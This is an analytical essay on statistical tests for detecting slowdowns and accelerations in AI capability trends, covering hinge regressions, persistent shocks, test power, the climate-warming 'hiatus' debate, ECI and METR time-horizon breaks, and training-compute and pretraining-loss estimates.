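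### Breaks and lasting shocks

The thresholds above assume that errors do not carry over from one release to the next. If shocks last, an analyst who uses these thresholds will find breaks far too often. The table shows the results of two searches on the example's ten numbers, treated first as measurement noise and then as lasting shocks. The true slope is 4 in both cases.

| The ten numbers are | Largest hinge t in the scores (threshold about 3.2) | Largest t for a change in the average gain (threshold about 3.5) |
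|---|---|---|
| measurement noise | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| lasting shocks | −4.7 | −2.5 |

In the series with lasting shocks, the scores appear to show a highly significant slowdown at the seventh release, even after adjusting for the search for the break date. Three negative shocks in a row flattened the end of the series. The test on the gains is the valid one because the gains in this series are independent, and it does not reject a constant slope.

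When the only noise in the scores is measurement noise, testing only the gains would be safe but would make a real change harder to detect. If the slope halves, with seven releases on each side of the change, the expected t is about −3.3 for the scores but only −1.1 for the gains.

Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that the reverse mistake is also possible, because a series that returns reliably to its trend can look like a random walk if the trend has a single break. A straight line fitted across the break leaves long runs of residuals on one side, which look like lasting shocks in a unit-root test. When Perron allowed for a drop in level at the crash of 1929 and a lower slope after the oil shock of 1973, most of the long American series in the study no longer appeared to have a unit root. Perron took those dates as given, but economists single them out partly because of what output did next.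 Later versions of the test estimate the break date from the data and require stronger evidence to reject a unit root. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish broken trends from unit roots among three innovations that transformed applied work on time series.

So the test for a break and the test for whether shocks last each depend on the other's result. Two methods from 2009 address this problem. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Robert Taylor calculate one statistic from the scores and another from the gains, then take a weighted average. The weights depend on the data, and in a long series nearly all the weight goes to the appropriate statistic. Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu instead estimate the share of a deviation that remains in the next period and adjust the regression for it. If the estimate is close enough to one, they set it to exactly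 one, which makes the test a test on the gains. Casini and Perron report that the Perron–Yabu test is more powerful overall.

Both methods are designed for much longer records. The Perron–Yabu test counts an estimate as "close enough" to one if it is within 1/√n of one, which for ten releases means above 0.68. As noted earlier, the average estimate from ten releases is well below that even when shocks are permanent. The test corrects for this bias, but the correction can't make up for how little information ten scores contain. Reporting the tests on both the scores and the gains is more informative. If they disagree, the conclusion depends on whether shocks last, and the analyst should say so.

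### How many releases it takes to see a real slowdown

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change that really happened. Suppose n releases come before a known date and n after it. The estimated change in slope then has a standard error of

s·√(24 / (n(n² − 1)))

for the hinge and for two separate lines alike. With the example's noise (s = 2.28), the table shows the chance of detecting a fall in the slope from 4 points per release to 2.

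| Releases on each side | Standard error | Chance of detecting a halved slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.02 | 38% |
| 6 | 0.77 | 62% |
| 7 | 0.61 | 84% |

An 80% chance of detecting the slowdown therefore requires about seven releases on each side of it. If releases are quarterly, that means waiting 21 months after the slowdown begins, by which time capability is 14 points below the old trend. With only five releases on each side, the pace would have to fall from 4 points per release to about 0.6 for the chance of detection to reach 80%. Searching for the date of the slowdown raises the detection threshold and lowers the 38% chance to just over 20%.

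Failure to find a slowdown is weak evidence of steady progress. If a test on ten releases would detect a halved slope only 38% of the time, it would miss 62% of slowdowns of that size. It would also show no significant change in 95% of cases where progress was steady, so that result favours steady progress by only about 1.5 to 1.

A longer history makes a slowdown easier to detect. If the slowdown's date is known and twenty releases precede it, four releases after it are enough for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detection takes much longer if shocks persist. If the gains vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.28, about 22 gains are needed on each side of the slowdown, which means five and a half years of quarterly releases after it.

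The time needed also depends on the precision and frequency of the tests. The error in a slope shrinks with the length of the record to the power 3/2, so if only measurement noise matters, the necessary time is roughly proportional to

(noise / change in slope)^(2/3) × (releases per year)^(−1/3)

Halving the noise shortens the wait by 37%, while doubling the number of releases shortens it by only 21%. The formula also shows that slowdowns are harder to detect than accelerations of the same ratio. In the example, doubling the slope adds 4 points per release and halving it subtracts 2, so the halving takes about 1.6 times as long to detect.

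### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly they could detect a sudden acceleration with their capability index. They simulated AI models whose capability rose in a straight line until a chosen date and then rose two, four or eight times as fast. A typical set-up had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a quarter of the benchmarks. They discarded scores below 5% or above 95% and estimated the models' capabilities from the rest. They then fitted a line with one break to the leading models, and declared an acceleration if the later slope was more than a set multiple of the earlier one.

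With moderate noise, this procedure detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if every model accelerated, and took longer if only a quarter of them did. Raising the noise eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, multiplied the detection time by 4.1 on average. This is close to the factor of 8^(2/3) = 4 given by the formula above.

The size of the acceleration made little difference, which the formula does not predict. This may be partly because noise alone often produced false detections. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the procedure still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the procedure detected every one, fewer than one in four detections would be correct.

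In its public summary of the work, Epoch AI says the method reliably detects a two-fold speed-up within two to three months, but leaves out the rate of false alarms. The paper is more careful and recommends using the method alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

The simulations may also overstate how quickly an acceleration can be detected. In the typical set-up, the noise is about a seventh of a year's progress, the same as in the ten-release example, but 60 models arrive each year instead of four. The published formula for the simulated capabilities includes noise before the acceleration but not after it. If the code does the same, detection is easier than it would be with real models. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break, and gradual ones would take longer to recognise.

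### The global-warming "hiatus"

Climate scientists have already had a long public argument about an apparent slowdown. In the early 2000s global temperatures seemed to rise more slowly than before, and Risbey (2018) mentions more than two hundred articles that discussed a "pause" or "hiatus". In HadCRUT4, a widely used temperature record, the trend was 0.17°C per decade from 1972 to 2000 and 0.03°C per decade from 2001 to 2014.

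Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, simulated 10,000 records in which the earlier trend and noise continued unchanged. The chance that a 14-year period fixed in advance would have a trend as low as the one observed in 2001–2014 was under 2%. But scientists had picked 2001–2014 because its trend was low, and the chance that at least one 14-year period between 1972 and 2014 would have such a low trend was 31%. For NASA's record, which covers the Arctic better, the same two chances were under 10% and 73%. For 2000–2012, another popular choice of dates, the chance of at least one period with such a low trend was 96% in NASA's record.

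The apparent pause in warming also depended on allowing a jump between the trend lines, as the false slowdown in the ten releases does. A simple comparison of two separate lines through the HadCRUT4 data showed clearly different slopes, but the Chow test gave a p-value of 0.064, even before correcting for the choice of date. When Rahmstorf and colleagues required the lines to meet, none of five temperature records showed a change with even 80% confidence.

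By 2023, after a run of record heat, people were debating whether warming had accelerated. Beaulieu and colleagues examined yearly temperatures from 1970 to 2023 in the newer version of the HadCRUT record. The largest difference in slope came at 2012, after which warming was 53% faster. The test statistic was 1.53, below both the threshold of 2.01 for a year fixed in advance and the threshold of 3.11 for a year found by searching. To reach the higher threshold, warming since 2012 would have had to be about twice as fast as before. Beaulieu and colleagues noted that a real acceleration might still have been under way. They estimated that a 35% change in the warming rate starting around 2010 would become detectable only in about 2035.

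The 2023 temperature was above the 99th percentile of the forecasts from the earlier trend. One extreme value is evidence that something unusual happened that year, but it is weak evidence about the slope.

Researchers made progress by reducing the noise. El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun all move temperatures for a few years, and scientists measure each of them independently. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), Foster and Rahmstorf estimated these effects and subtracted them from five temperature records. They then used a hinge test and found a change in 2013 or 2014 in all five, with over 99% confidence after allowing for the search over possible dates. The same test on the unadjusted data still did not reach 95%. Foster and Rahmstorf had been among those who found no significant slowdown or acceleration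 in 2017, and both conclusions were reasonable for the data used.

The replies focused on the adjustment. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considered the methods generally sound but objected that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact, although the size of each correction is uncertain. *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming* (2026) pointed out that some seasonal variation remains in the monthly data. Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, quoted the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who called removing El Niño "more of an art than a science". Beaulieu told Tandon that the agreement among the five records was reassuring but that the acceleration might be temporary.

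Researchers agree more widely that warming has sped up than on how fast it is now. Foster and Rahmstorf reject a constant rate with both of their models, but their hinge implies a current rate of 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade and their smooth curve implies 0.25 to 0.29°C. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026), which uses a structural model with no break date, also supports an acceleration. Vera-Valdés, using a gently bending curve and correcting for repeated testing, detects it in three of the five records. According to a 2024 reaction published by the Science Media Centre, satellite and ocean data, which vary less from year to year, already showed the Earth's heating rate rising.

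AI analysts have much shorter records than climate scientists, and no physical theory that predicts the noise. But unlike climate scientists, they can repeat their measurements, by testing an old model again with the same questions, agent software and hardware as a new one. Retesting is likely to do more to settle a disputed slowdown than another statistical test on the published scores.

### Checks to make before announcing a slowdown

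The order matters, because an error at an early step can make every later one misleading.

1. Check the scale. Convert percentages to log-odds or use an index such as ECI, and give time horizons as logarithms. See whether the slowdown survives on a second reasonable scale.

2. Find the error bars, and separate errors that affect one model from those that all the models share. Note any change in the tasks, agent software or provider near the supposed break.

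3. Repeat the analysis with a different selection of models. Compare record-setters with all the main releases, and large models with earlier large models. Plot everything against release dates.

4. Fit trends to the scores before looking at the gains. Use a hinge unless there is a reason to expect a jump. Then test the gains as well, in case shocks last.

5. Simulate steady progress. Generate several thousand series with a constant slope, realistic noise and the actual release dates, some with lasting shocks and some without. Put each through the whole procedure, including the selection of models, and count how many show a slowdown as large as the real one.

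6. Include the choice of date in that simulation. If the chart suggested the date, let the program pick the most striking date in every simulated series. Count the other benchmarks and earlier versions of the chart that someone has already searched.

7. Calculate the power. State the smallest slowdown that the data had an 80% chance of revealing. "No sign of a fall of more than 85%" is a fair description of a negative result from the ten releases, while "progress is steady" is not.

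8. Publish a forecast that new releases can refute. For the fourteenth release in the example, the straight line predicts 151 and the hinge at the fifth release predicts 145. The gap is more than twice the typical measurement error, and four more quarterly releases would give a reader who doubts the slowdown a fair chance to prove it wrong.

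## What has been found in AI capability measures

Most published claims about a change of pace in AI capabilities report an acceleration. They need the same checks as claims of a slowdown.

### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI searched for a break in the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date, tried 5,000 dates, and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards.

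BIC was lower for the broken line (47.0) than for a single line (50.4), which favours the break. With 17 records, however, BIC is lower for a broken line roughly one time in six even when progress is steady. Epoch's figures imply a t-statistic of about 3.2 for the change in slope. After a search over that many dates, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 3.1, assuming independent errors and evenly spaced records, so the change is only just significant.

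The early records are the weakest part of the data. Only six came before the break, four of them between December 2021 and March 2022. Two of those four, Gopher and GLaM, appeared five days apart and differ by five points. Three early models (Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) account for three quarters of the squared residuals from the broken line. Epoch warns that scores before 2023 have very wide intervals, but reports that leaving those models out does not change its conclusions much.

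Epoch also refitted the lines to resampled data. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The broken line had the lower BIC in about 80% of resamples, but this overstates the support for it, because a resample of 17 records typically contains only 11 different ones and BIC is calculated as if the copies were new evidence.

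If shocks last, it is safer to test the yearly gains. In the four years starting on 17 December 2021, the best score rose by 9.6, 7.2, 16.5 and 11.7 points. The last two gains average 5.7 points more than the first two, but the t-statistic for that difference is 2.1, and with only four gains it would have to exceed 4.3 to be significant at the 5% level.

Later AI models provide a better test than any of these statistics. The table extends three statistical models of the 17 records to 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a new record.

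| Model of the 17 records | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| One straight line | 156.9 |
| Random walk with a constant average pace | 161.0 |
| Broken line | 163.0 |
| Actual score of Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The actual score comes from a later edition of the index, in which Gemini 3 Pro, the last of the 17 records, scores 0.9 points lower than before. That difference is too small to account for the straight line's error. The random walk did much better, so it is still possible that the average pace never changed and that 2024 brought some unusually large lasting shocks.

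### Reasoning models and the year before them

In its April 2026 comparison, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The measures were ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code without using outside tools.

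Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off, measured how well it predicted the following six months, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

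This method is less likely than BIC to favor a bend that merely follows noise, because such a bend tends to predict badly. But it does not remove hindsight. The ECI test starts in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models came out, when nobody could have drawn a separate line for them. The six-month windows also overlap, so a curve that predicts best in one will probably predict best in the next.

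A single straight line predicted WeirdML best. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. It also notes that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test had little chance of detecting a break. The result is weak evidence that progress on such tasks stayed steady.

Using data to August 2026, Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The lower figure depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, the nine non-reasoning records rise at nearly 11 points a year.

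GPT-4's score may be too high. Its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the version OpenAI released three months later scored 121.9. Using that lower score for March 2023 would raise the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 8.3 points a year. A record score that is too high by chance can produce a flat year followed by an apparent acceleration, which may explain some of the contrast between the two groups.

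Models without written reasoning were also improving quickly during 2024, which fits a break in the spring better than one in September, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch acknowledges that several changes came within a few months, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power for each answer. Sorting models by whether they reason cannot separate the effects of these changes.

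### Break dates in the time horizons

A LessWrong user ran a similar test on the logarithm of METR's record time horizons. A broken line had a lower BIC than a straight one. The user then refitted both lines several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the AI models, and the broken line usually still had the lower BIC.

A commenter who had worked on this kind of regression warned that the position of the break tends to be unstable, and asked for its distribution. Across refits that each left out a random fifth of the data, the median break date was 2024.31, or late April 2024. Half of the dates fell between February and May of that year, but the 5th percentile was 2023.0 and the 95th was 2024.36. The true uncertainty is larger, because the refits share most of their data. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the data produces only half the spread that new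 samples would.

Another commenter objected that an extra line segment always improves the fit. The commenter considered BIC's penalty for the extra segment arbitrary and preferred to start from explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line, and then update them. This approach is also useful for reading Epoch's ECI result, where the reported Bayes factor of 5.7 would turn odds of 4 to 1 against a break into only 1.4 to 1 in favour of one.

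Epoch's analysis of the METR data found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, six months after the LessWrong median date of April. The first reasoning models came out shortly before October, so they could explain an acceleration then but not one in April.

Many criticisms of METR's chart concern the level of the horizons and matter little for the date or size of a break in the trend. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. Only an error whose proportional size varies with task length would bend the trend line.

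In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that AI time horizons on cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for models since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The institute said it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or part of a new trend.

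An estimate that nearly halves in three months is too imprecise for two more models to show a further change. Both models also had success rates near 100% on the institute's longest tasks, even with a cap on the text they could process. Without the cap, the institute could not have calculated reliable horizons. Unless it adds harder tasks, its chart will soon be unable to show a slowdown or an acceleration.

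### Counting discoveries

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined whether language models have raised the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Their study, listed in METR's *Notes* as *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, uses public records of discoveries in those fields.

A monthly count of discoveries is already a series of gains. A lucky benchmark score raises one gain and lowers the next, but a lucky month of discoveries does not lower the next month's count, because each discovery is counted in only one month. The counts are still noisy. If discoveries arrive independently and average N a month, the monthly count has a standard deviation of √N. An analyst comparing two periods of equal length needs about 23 discoveries in the first to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate doubled in the second.

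Counts of newly found software flaws can also create a false slowdown. A new tool may quickly find flaws that people had overlooked for years. Once it has cleared that backlog, the count will fall, even if the tool keeps improving. The number of people searching and the delay before they publish can also change the count.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

The strongest claim of a recent acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

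The assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi compares the new ratio with the ratio of about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. He accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

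Three more models at the end of the series help a great deal in showing whether Anthropic's scores jumped once or began to climb more steeply. But they also strongly influence the fitted slope, and models from one company within four months probably share many of their methods and some of their luck.

Inconsistent dating could also distort the comparison. If an analyst dates unreleased models by the end of training and older ones by their release, the newest points shift earlier. With a two-month delay between training and release, a year of progress would seem to take ten months, which makes the pace look 20% faster.

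The ratio depends just as much on the earlier period. In its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because the growth rate at Anthropic was unusually low from 2023 to 2025 and partly because the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, for instance by giving too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen further.

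In August 2025, Anthropic's best model was 5.6 points behind GPT-5 on public ECI scores. By June 2026, Anthropic's best score had risen by 18 points and was the highest of any developer, while the overall best score had risen by 12.5. Almost a third of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the leader.

For the public frontier as a whole, the evidence of a new acceleration is weaker. The seven records by reasoning models up to October 2025 rise at 12.6 points a year, and the six from then until June 2026 rise at 17.3. The difference of 4.7 has a standard error of 2.6, so it is not statistically significant even if the analyst chose October as the breakpoint before seeing the data.

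Drawing on more than the index, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some members of METR's team disagreed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help others go faster.

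### Slowdowns that did not last

Claims of a slowdown have so far held up less well than claims of acceleration. Progress appeared to stall after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The table shows the ECI records from that period and their distance from the line Epoch fitted a year later.

| Model | Date | Score | Gain | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
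| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | +0.1 |

GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend. The next record was only slightly higher, so a chart of gains in October would have made it look as if progress had nearly stopped. Two months later, the frontier was back on the trend.

Large and small gains mostly alternate in this series. In nine of the 11 pairs of consecutive gains between reasoning-model records up to June 2026, one gain is above average and the other below. Noise alone would produce about seven such pairs, and the uneven gaps between releases probably add to the alternation.

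Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, recounts that the podcaster Rob Wiblin looked at the data early in 2026, concluded that AI development was in a slump, and later publicly reversed that view. Wiblin came to see Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, as the key breakthrough.

Longer comparisons were less misleading because chance variation in a single release's score has much less effect on them. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of the year. The best FrontierMath score had risen from about 10% to 25%.

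METR's tests of Opus 4.5 could also be read as showing either rapid progress or none, depending on the success threshold. The model's 50% time horizon was a record 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

METR derives the 50% and 80% horizons from one fitted curve. The 50% horizon is usually about five times the 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 the ratio was almost 11, because its curve was unusually flat. A flatter curve shortens the 80% horizon in particular. The apparent stall ended within a few months, when Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, though METR had changed some of its tasks in the meantime.

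The record plateaued again in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record on 9 June, and none of the roughly 20 models that Epoch added over the next nine weeks beat it. By 13 August the record was two points below the extended trend line, but still within the 90% range for the next record. GPT-6 Astra later ended the plateau with a score of 166.

### Naam's evidence from real work

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) makes a more substantial argument for pessimism. It uses records of how often AI completes tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give it. After allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, Naam finds a time horizon at 80% success of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on ECI and METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer.

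These are comparisons of levels. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's recent pace of one doubling every 4.2 months, ability on OpenAI's real tasks would lag ability on the benchmark by about 21 months. That matters a lot to anyone who reads METR's horizons as a measure of useful work. But if the lag is constant, ability on both kinds of task is growing at the same rate.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. That comparison covers only four months. METR's pace implies just under one doubling in that time, as does Epoch's trend of 14 ECI points a year under Naam's rule that five points correspond to one doubling at 80% success. If the estimate at each end of the period has an error of 20%, the measured growth has a standard error of almost 0.4 doublings, so an observed growth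 of half a doubling would be compatible with the forecast.

The tasks may have changed too. Benchmarks keep the same tasks for every model, but researchers who see an AI agent improve will probably give it harder and vaguer work. Suppose 10% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must complete 89% of the possible ones. On a curve with METR's usual steepness, this cuts the 80% horizon by more than half. If the share of impossible requests stays at 10%, the horizon's growth rate doesn't change, but if the share rises from zero to 10% over four months, it can cancel out a doubling of ability.

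Naam's adjustment covers unclear requests and tool errors, and the essay maintains that uncertainty about the adjustment does not change the overall conclusions. The adjustment would have to track month-to-month changes in the work to protect the growth estimate. OpenAI changed its method between its September and November publications, so analysts should check where the two series overlap before joining them.

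Growth can also fall below a forecast without slowing. To show that the pace fell in June, Naam would need to compare OpenAI's growth after June with its growth earlier in the year. The wider argument can be tested in early 2027, when OpenAI's 80% horizon should pass half an hour if real tasks follow METR's pace.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, had already objected on similar grounds to readings of the Mythos Preview jump, arguing that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the new methods probably work best in coding and mathematics. The second point is a reason to doubt that the gains extend to other work, but it does not show that progress in coding and mathematics has slowed.

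### Why agreement proves less than it seems to

ECI, METR's horizons, the mathematics index and the cyber tests all rose faster after 2024, which looks like strong confirmation. But their errors are related. If k measures have equally large errors with a correlation of r between each pair, averaging them is worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent measures. Three measures with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.25.

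Some of the indices share data. FrontierMath results, for instance, enter both ECI and the mathematics index. Laboratories use reinforcement learning mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and most of these benchmarks consist of such tasks. All the indices can therefore rise together even if progress on other kinds of work has not accelerated.

The measures also cover many of the same models. Four tests agree about o1, so its result is unlikely to be luck on one of them. This agreement doesn't show whether o1 was a lasting shock or the start of a steeper trend, since either would raise every measure at once, and results from later models are needed to distinguish them.

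In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd contrasted outside estimates that put Mythos Preview on the ECI trend with Anthropic's version of the index, which showed about six months of progress in just over two months. A reader pointed out that both came from the same Anthropic scores. The two results were therefore not independent evidence, and they differed because people had analysed the scores differently.

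Todd suggested watching revenue, although it is less closely related to capability. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which is equivalent to growing 81-fold in a year. Todd doubted that such growth could continue. Revenue also depends on prices, marketing and the supply of computing power.

### Which findings survive

The 2024 acceleration has the best support. It appears in several measures of programming and mathematics, and the scores of models released after the analysis stayed close to the faster trend. The new pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, and the timing of the change is too uncertain to attribute it to reasoning models. A few large, lasting shocks would explain the scores almost as well as a permanently steeper slope.

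Progress has probably accelerated further at Anthropic since October 2025, but this is unproven for the best publicly available models. Outsiders can check METR's figure once Anthropic releases the models behind it, or their successors, and Epoch scores them.

No claim of a slowdown in these capability measures has held up yet. The stalls of late 2025 and summer 2026 ended with the next few records. Naam's finding that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work still stands, but the evidence that the gap is widening consists of four months of data from one company.

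## Training compute and pretraining loss

Capability measures apply to finished models, while training compute and pretraining loss cover earlier stages of development. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and pretraining loss measures how badly the base model (the model as it stands after pretraining) predicts text. Compute can fall or loss can rise from one model to the next without any error in the data, because developers decide how large to make each model.

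### Estimating one training run

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Developers seldom publish the figures behind such a trend, so analysts reconstruct them. If they know a model's number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D, they use

C ≈ 6ND

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If analysts know about the hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed achieved in practice. For example, 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations if they run at 40% of that speed for 90 days.

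Mistakes in these inputs multiply. If three of them are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the result is typically wrong by a factor of two. Epoch grades the estimates in its database by their 90% ranges, from a factor of three either way for the best documented to a factor of about thirty for the most speculative. The table shows how often the second of two successive estimates would be lower than the first if compute grew 4.5-fold a year and the errors were independent.

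| 90% range of each estimate | Models a year apart | Models six months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 6% | 21% |
| Within a factor of 10 | 22% | 35% |
| Within a factor of 30 | 30% | 40% |

### Why compute seemed to shrink after GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5 at about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, and Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much less. If GPT-5 used a third as much, training compute rose about tenfold in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, then fell at a rate of twelvefold a year between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

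A lucky benchmark score also produces a large gain followed by a loss, but GPT-4.5's high training compute was not due to luck. After training it, OpenAI found that it could get more capability for its money by giving a smaller model more training after pretraining. The later fall in compute was a decision about one product. It is weak evidence of how much compute OpenAI would use for its next very large model, so a forecast for that model should start from GPT-4.5.

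The compute estimates alone can't establish a fall. If each estimate is accurate to within a factor of three, the ratio of two estimates is accurate only to within a factor of 4.7, so a threefold difference could easily be an error. The totals also depend on whether analysts count a base model's pretraining again for each release that shares it. OpenAI's loss figures, discussed below, are better evidence.

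### Estimates that are all too high

Averaging 16 estimates on a log scale reduces a typical independent error from a factor of two to a factor of 1.2, but it does not reduce an error that the estimates share. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high.

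Overestimating by a constant factor doesn't change the growth rate, as with METR's task times. But if the overestimate grew from nothing to a factor of four over two years, a quantity that actually doubled each year would appear to quadruple each year.

The error in compute estimates could plausibly grow. When a developer publishes nothing, an analyst may infer a model's compute from its performance, by comparing it with older models whose compute is known. This overstates the compute if training has become more efficient since. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, efficiency nearly doubled every year, and a comparison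 with models two years older would overestimate compute by a factor of about 3.5. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁹ operations, so the rate for frontier models could be quite different.

Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, adds that many used far fewer. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 was about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023, and growth of 4.5-fold a year from there would give nearly 3 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026. That trend describes the largest runs at any company, so Kaplan's figures don't refute it. But anyone who assumed that a typical new Claude model was on the trend would have overestimated its compute by a factor of more than 25.

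### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company measures the losses on a part of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. The chart covers 13 models. The table lists eight for which the post, Kaplan or commentators give a figure or a close comparison.

| Model | Release | Loss | Fall from the row above |
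|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 0.01 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 0.028 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | −0.026 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | about 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 | about 0.03 |

Differencing this series gives a gain at GPT-4.5, an almost complete reversal at o3 and a recovery at GPT-5.5. Someone who applied the formulas for noisy scores would conclude that chance had improved GPT-4.5's value by about 0.027.

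That is very unlikely. thezvi, a blogger who reviewed the post, notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out code is small, but even a small amount can contain enough tokens to measure average loss precisely. Suppose there are 100,000 tokens, or roughly ten thousand lines of code, and the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2. All the models are tested on the same tokens and mostly have high losses on the same ones. If the correlation between two models' losses is 0.9, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.003. GPT-4.5's lead over its neighbours is nine or ten times that. Even if the tokens within each file are so similar that the effective sample size is only a tenth as large, the lead is still about three standard errors.

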